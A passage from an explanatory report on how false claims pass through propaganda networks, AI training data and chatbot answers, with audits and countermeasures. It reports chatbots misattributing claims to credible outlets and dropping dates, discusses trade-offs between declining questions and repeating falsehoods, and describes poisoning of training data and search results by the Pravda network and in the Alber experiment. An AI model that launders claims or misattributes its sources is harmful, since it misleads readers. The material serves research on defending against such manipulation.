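Researchers also used the belief to justify applications for public grants. Greenberg showed that the belief had gained more authority than the evidence justified, but he didn't show that it was false. The Scholarly Kitchen (2009), a blog about academic publishing, reported that four of the most authoritative papers came from a single laboratory and two of those used the same data without citing each other.

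The same blog post, written ten days after Greenberg's paper came out, wrongly said that the belief was about the muscles of Alzheimer's patients. The mistake is understandable, since beta amyloid is best known for its role in Alzheimer's disease. Because the post names Greenberg's paper, a reader can open the paper and catch the mistake in a minute.

Greenberg could map how papers cited one another only because scientific papers list their references. A model answering from memory doesn't list its sources, so nobody could map its claims in the same way.

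### How often chatbots repeat propaganda

Some people plant false claims on purpose. The Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites, publishes tens of thousands of articles a week. According to Lawfare, the network aims to dominate search results and influence AI models rather than reach human readers. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked ten chatbots about false claims that the network had spread. It reported that the chatbots repeated them a third of the time.

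Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) challenged that figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* They objected that NewsGuard hadn't published its full set of questions and had counted answers that repeated a claim together with answers that flagged it as disinformation. In their own test, run from Manchester and Bern, they asked four chatbots the same 13 questions several times and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported the false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site.

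Nearly all the citations came from Copilot, in response to questions about details that only Pravda had covered. Alyukov and colleagues find little sign of successful manipulation and conclude that the chatbots had encountered *data voids*, subjects on which a search returns little reliable text.

Voids and manipulation overlap more than the paper's title suggests, because a propagandist can create a void by inventing something. Lawfare gives the example of Jepp Hansen, an invented Danish fighter pilot who Russian state media said was killed in a strike on the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih. No honest reporter had ever written about him, so anyone who searched for his name would at first have found only the fabrication. In August 2025, NewsGuard asked ten chatbots whether the leader of Moldova's parliament had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. The Decoder reports that six repeated the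 invented remark as fact.

The newest large test is more encouraging. In *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard took 15 false stories that had spread since December 2025 on behalf of Russia, China or Iran, and wrote a neutral question and a leading one about each. One leading question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Six chatbots with web access debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time.

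NPR also checked four search engines, and counted a failure when the only relevant links on the first page repeated the false story uncritically. By that standard, the search engines failed more often than the chatbots. The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the links, and Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of the stories. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many "failed" answers contained useful context.

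One of the failures is a clear case of laundering. When NPR asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally, Meta AI answered that the claim came from a report in *Le Point*, a French news magazine. The magazine had reported no such thing, but pro-Russian sites had circulated a video that imitated it. Meta AI thus credited the claim to a far more credible source than it really had. It mentioned in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation, and many readers would have stopped before then.

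The failure rates in these audits vary widely. In January 2026, NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims, and the chatbots repeated them more than 28% of the time (*Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor*, 2026). *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* reports a failure rate of only 3% across 2,268 answers from four leading models about 63 fabrications. Much of the difference probably comes from which claims the auditors chose and how they scored answers. NPR, for instance, counted an answer as a failure if it opened with the false story and corrected it later.

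In the study of 63 fabrications, a further 16% of answers would have left a user unable to tell whether the claim was true, and these deserve as much attention as the 3%. Alyukov and colleagues found the same problem in the 30 answers that cited Pravda without supporting its claims. About a third of them presented Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports", and only one explicitly identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation.

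State media can also influence a model even when no single claim is false. *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* (Hendrix, 2026) discusses a study in *Nature* of how state control of the media affects models through their training data. As NPR summarizes it, models gave more favourable answers about China's government in Chinese than in English, and the pattern extended to other countries with little press freedom. Audits in English, including NPR's, would miss this.

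*AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, suggests that models cite state-aligned outlets so often because the outlets publish a great deal, reach the whole world and are easy to access, while many good newspapers charge for their articles.

### Respectable sources, misused

A claim can also gain false authority from an honest broadcaster. For the EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded 2,709 answers that the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to news questions in May and June 2025. They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common (31%), followed by accuracy problems (20%). The sourcing figure is high largely because of Gemini, which had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% or less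 for the others.

When asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini quoted a comedy segment from Radio France as if it were the broadcaster's reporting. It attributed another claim to a Wikipedia page. That page attributed the claim to "some media outlets", but its source was a single paywalled article in *Le Monde*. Copilot told a BBC journalist that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, based on a BBC article from 2006. The article may have been accurate when it was published, but Copilot left out the date and falsely presented the trial as current.

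The broadcasters have a stake in the result, since they want AI companies to credit their work and give it more attention. They also graded systems that are now old. In the BBC's results, the share of answers with a significant problem had already fallen from 51% to 37% in about six months.

### Small amounts of false text in training

Removing a bad page from search results doesn't help if the model learned its claim in training. One experiment suggests that a model can learn false claims from very little text. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes how Alber and colleagues made medical misinformation 0.001% of a model's training data. Harmful answers to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%, but the model's scores on standard language tests stayed the same, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed the problem.

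In a collection the size of Olmo 3's, 0.001% is about 97,000 web pages. Propagandists could plausibly write that many. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) searched Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers train on, for English-language Pravda articles. The archive held 37 in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. DFRLab says this will "almost certainly skew" what models say about Russian foreign policy.

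That prediction seems stronger than the evidence supports. Filters would remove some of those articles, and even all 40,000 would be only about 0.0004% of a collection like Olmo's. But Pravda's share of the pages on a given topic may matter more than its share of the whole collection. If the web has 50 pages about a particular laboratory in Armenia and 40 of them are from Pravda, the model will learn mostly Pravda's version.

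### When models write the sources

Models increasingly read text that other models wrote. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that AI wrote all or part of about 9% of US news articles, and notes that people now use models to create entire encyclopedias. If a search returned ten US news articles at random, the chance that at least one was at least partly AI-written would be 1 − 0.91¹⁰, or about 61%. Many of the articles AI helped write are presumably accurate, and in some the AI may only have tidied the prose.

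Agreement between sources can mislead when the sources aren't independent. If five travel sites each ask a chatbot when the footbridge closed and publish the answer in their own style, they are repeating one report and add no evidence to it, but they share no wording that would reveal the copying. Any method that estimates reliability from agreement would overrate all five sites. Using five different chatbots would help less than it seems, because the models learned from much the same text and search the same web.

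An AI-written encyclopedia makes this worse, since readers and models treat encyclopedia entries as fact-checked. If a model wrote the entry from the five travel sites and another model later cites it, anyone who checks the citation will find the forum post's claim stated as fact, without the original "I think".

### Breaking the chain

Each of the five steps offers a chance to stop a false claim:

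| Step | Countermeasure | Cost | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weak source publishes the claim | Publish accurate pages on the same subject quickly | Reporters' time, and more attention for the false claim | Searches still return only one group of sites |
| Copies multiply | Group pages by origin before counting them | The system may merge reports that are really independent | Confidence rises when a tester adds reworded copies of one page |
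| A model absorbs or retrieves it | Screen training text, fetched pages and answers against trusted references | False alarms, especially about new findings | General test scores hold steady while answers about planted claims get worse |
| The model leaves out the source and the doubt | Put the real source and any serious doubt at the start of the answer | Longer answers | The named source never made the claim, or the caveat comes last |
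| Others cite the answer | Label model-written text, and give users the original page to cite | Many companies have to cooperate, and anyone can delete a label | The oldest page that anyone can find for a claim is itself model-written |

Of the five, publishing accurate pages has the strongest evidence, most of it from fact checks. The evidence for grouping copies is indirect. Training made one small model much less swayed by repeated text, but the repeats were exact, which makes them far easier to detect than five rewritten travel pages.

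Alber and colleagues tested a screen that checks medical answers against a database of established medical relationships. It caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful. The second figure depends heavily on how common harmful answers are. If half the answers in the test were harmful, the screen must have flagged about 21% of the harmless ones. At that rate, in ordinary use, where perhaps one answer in 100 is harmful, only about 4% of flagged answers would be harmful. The screen could still be useful for choosing which answers to check again, but blocking everything it flagged would also block about a fifth of the harmless answers.

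*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* recommends provenance checks for fetched pages and tests with deliberately misleading medical content. NPR's results give some support to checking sources before writing, since state-aligned sites appeared more often in the answers where Claude failed to debunk a story than in those where it succeeded. This doesn't prove that the sites caused the failures, because stories with few good sources are harder to debunk anyway.

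Models can already include the source of a claim and the doubts about it when they repeat it. When NPR asked how many people had signed a petition for the resignation of Taiwan's president, ChatGPT replied that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited data. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy specialist at the University of Washington, told NPR that asking a chatbot to look at the evidence and sources again usually produces a better answer. A developer could build this second check into the system, but replies would be slower and more expensive. The EBU and BBC toolkit lists failures to monitor, including unverifiable sourcing claims and an over-confident tone.

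Labels for model-written text have the least evidence behind them. Marchal and colleagues propose technical systems for recording provenance, but a label helps only if it remains when somebody copies the text into an email. Sending people to the original page is also difficult because there may not be one. NPR cites a study from Washington University in St. Louis in which the cited sources did not support about one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews, mostly because those claims had no citation.

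### Correcting a claim that a model has learned

A model that searches the web can, in principle, use a correction as soon as it is published. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested this in 2026 by questioning Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT just before it published each fact check, and again afterwards. It recorded 39 major errors in five months, though this count doesn't measure how often the models were wrong. Many of the errors disappeared after publication. For example, every model that had accepted a fake picture of a broken aircraft window later got it right.

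Other errors remained. Two Gemini models still described an AI-generated image of Earth as a real photograph from the Artemis II Moon mission. Grok stopped attributing an invented remark to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then denied that he was mayor. Google replied that Full Fact had used outdated models through a channel for developers, and that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims.

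Fact checks may also help by being in a model's training data. In the study of 63 fabrications, models rejected 93% of those that a certified fact-checking organization had debunked and 76% of the others. They also echoed the wording of fact checks published before their training ended. This fits the suggestion that separate articles correcting a claim could work even though a warning on the false page does little. But fact checkers tend to choose prominent claims that other reporters also cover, so the fact checks may not explain the whole difference. The percentages also imply that only about three in ten of the fabrications had a fact check.

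A model that trusts anything labeled a fact check would be easy to exploit. Russia's state-backed War on Fakes project already publishes propaganda presented as fact-checking.

Retractions tend to come late. The preprint server withdrew the bixonimania paper on 10 April 2026, 23 months after posting it. By then, publicity had probably done more to correct the claim than the withdrawal did, because so many articles now describe the disease as a hoax that a new model's training data would very likely include some of them. Ordinary false claims don't get this kind of publicity.

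A developer who knows of a false claim can train the model on corrections, but then has to check that the correction works beyond the specific cases it was trained on. Magnus notes that when a chatbot stops giving a notorious wrong answer, outsiders can't tell whether it has improved in general or somebody has fixed that one case. After NPR sent Microsoft the questions on which Bing's summaries had failed, those questions no longer produced a summary. That protects anyone who types the same question, but perhaps not someone who words it differently. A proper test of a correction about bixonimania would describe itchy eyes and long hours at a screen without using the name.

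None of this reaches the people who have already read the wrong answer. A newspaper can print a correction where its regular readers may see it. A chatbot company could notify affected users, but only by keeping and searching their conversations, and many users would reasonably object to that.

### Early reports that turn out to be true

On 30 December 2019 Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, told a group of former classmates online that seven people had caught SARS. Police made him sign a statement that he had spread false rumours. A system that ignored weakly sourced claims would have ignored this one, since the only evidence was a private message from a doctor who didn't specialise in infectious disease, and the authorities contradicted it. People who object to such systems have cases like this in mind, because true reports of new events often begin with one little-known person.

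Chatbots that decline questions avoid repeating some false claims but also withhold some useful answers. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) explains that developers had made chatbots decline fewer questions and let them search the web, which made the chatbots more useful for some prompts but also led them to spread more falsehoods. In NewsGuard's tests, chatbots declined 31% of questions in August 2024 and none a year later, according to the EBU and BBC report. Over the same period, the share of responses that repeated a false claim rose from 18% to 35%, according to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025). By subtraction, the share that neither declined nor repeated a false claim rose from 51% to 65%. Answering every question therefore added 14 points of better answers and 17 points of false ones, though the two tests used different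 claims.

The best reply to the objection is that a model can report an early claim with its source. It could have said that a Wuhan doctor had described seven cases of SARS to colleagues and that officials disputed this. That answer would have been true even though Li had misidentified the disease, which was new and caused by a virus related to the SARS virus. A flat assertion that SARS had returned would have been false, and saying nothing would have withheld a useful warning from the people who asked.

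Naming the source isn't always enough, though. If a model has strong evidence that a claim is false, it should say so first, because writing "conflicting reports" would suggest doubt that doesn't exist. Repeating an accusation against a private person can also do harm, even with the source named. English defamation law generally treats someone who repeats an accusation as if they had made it, and adding "according to an anonymous post" is no defence.

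Whether a model repeats an unconfirmed claim should depend on what happens if the claim is wrong. If one resident posts that the tap water smells of petrol, a model can pass that on at once, with the source, because drinking bottled water for a day does little harm. If the same resident names a neighbour who supposedly poisoned the water, the model should leave out the name until there is much better evidence.
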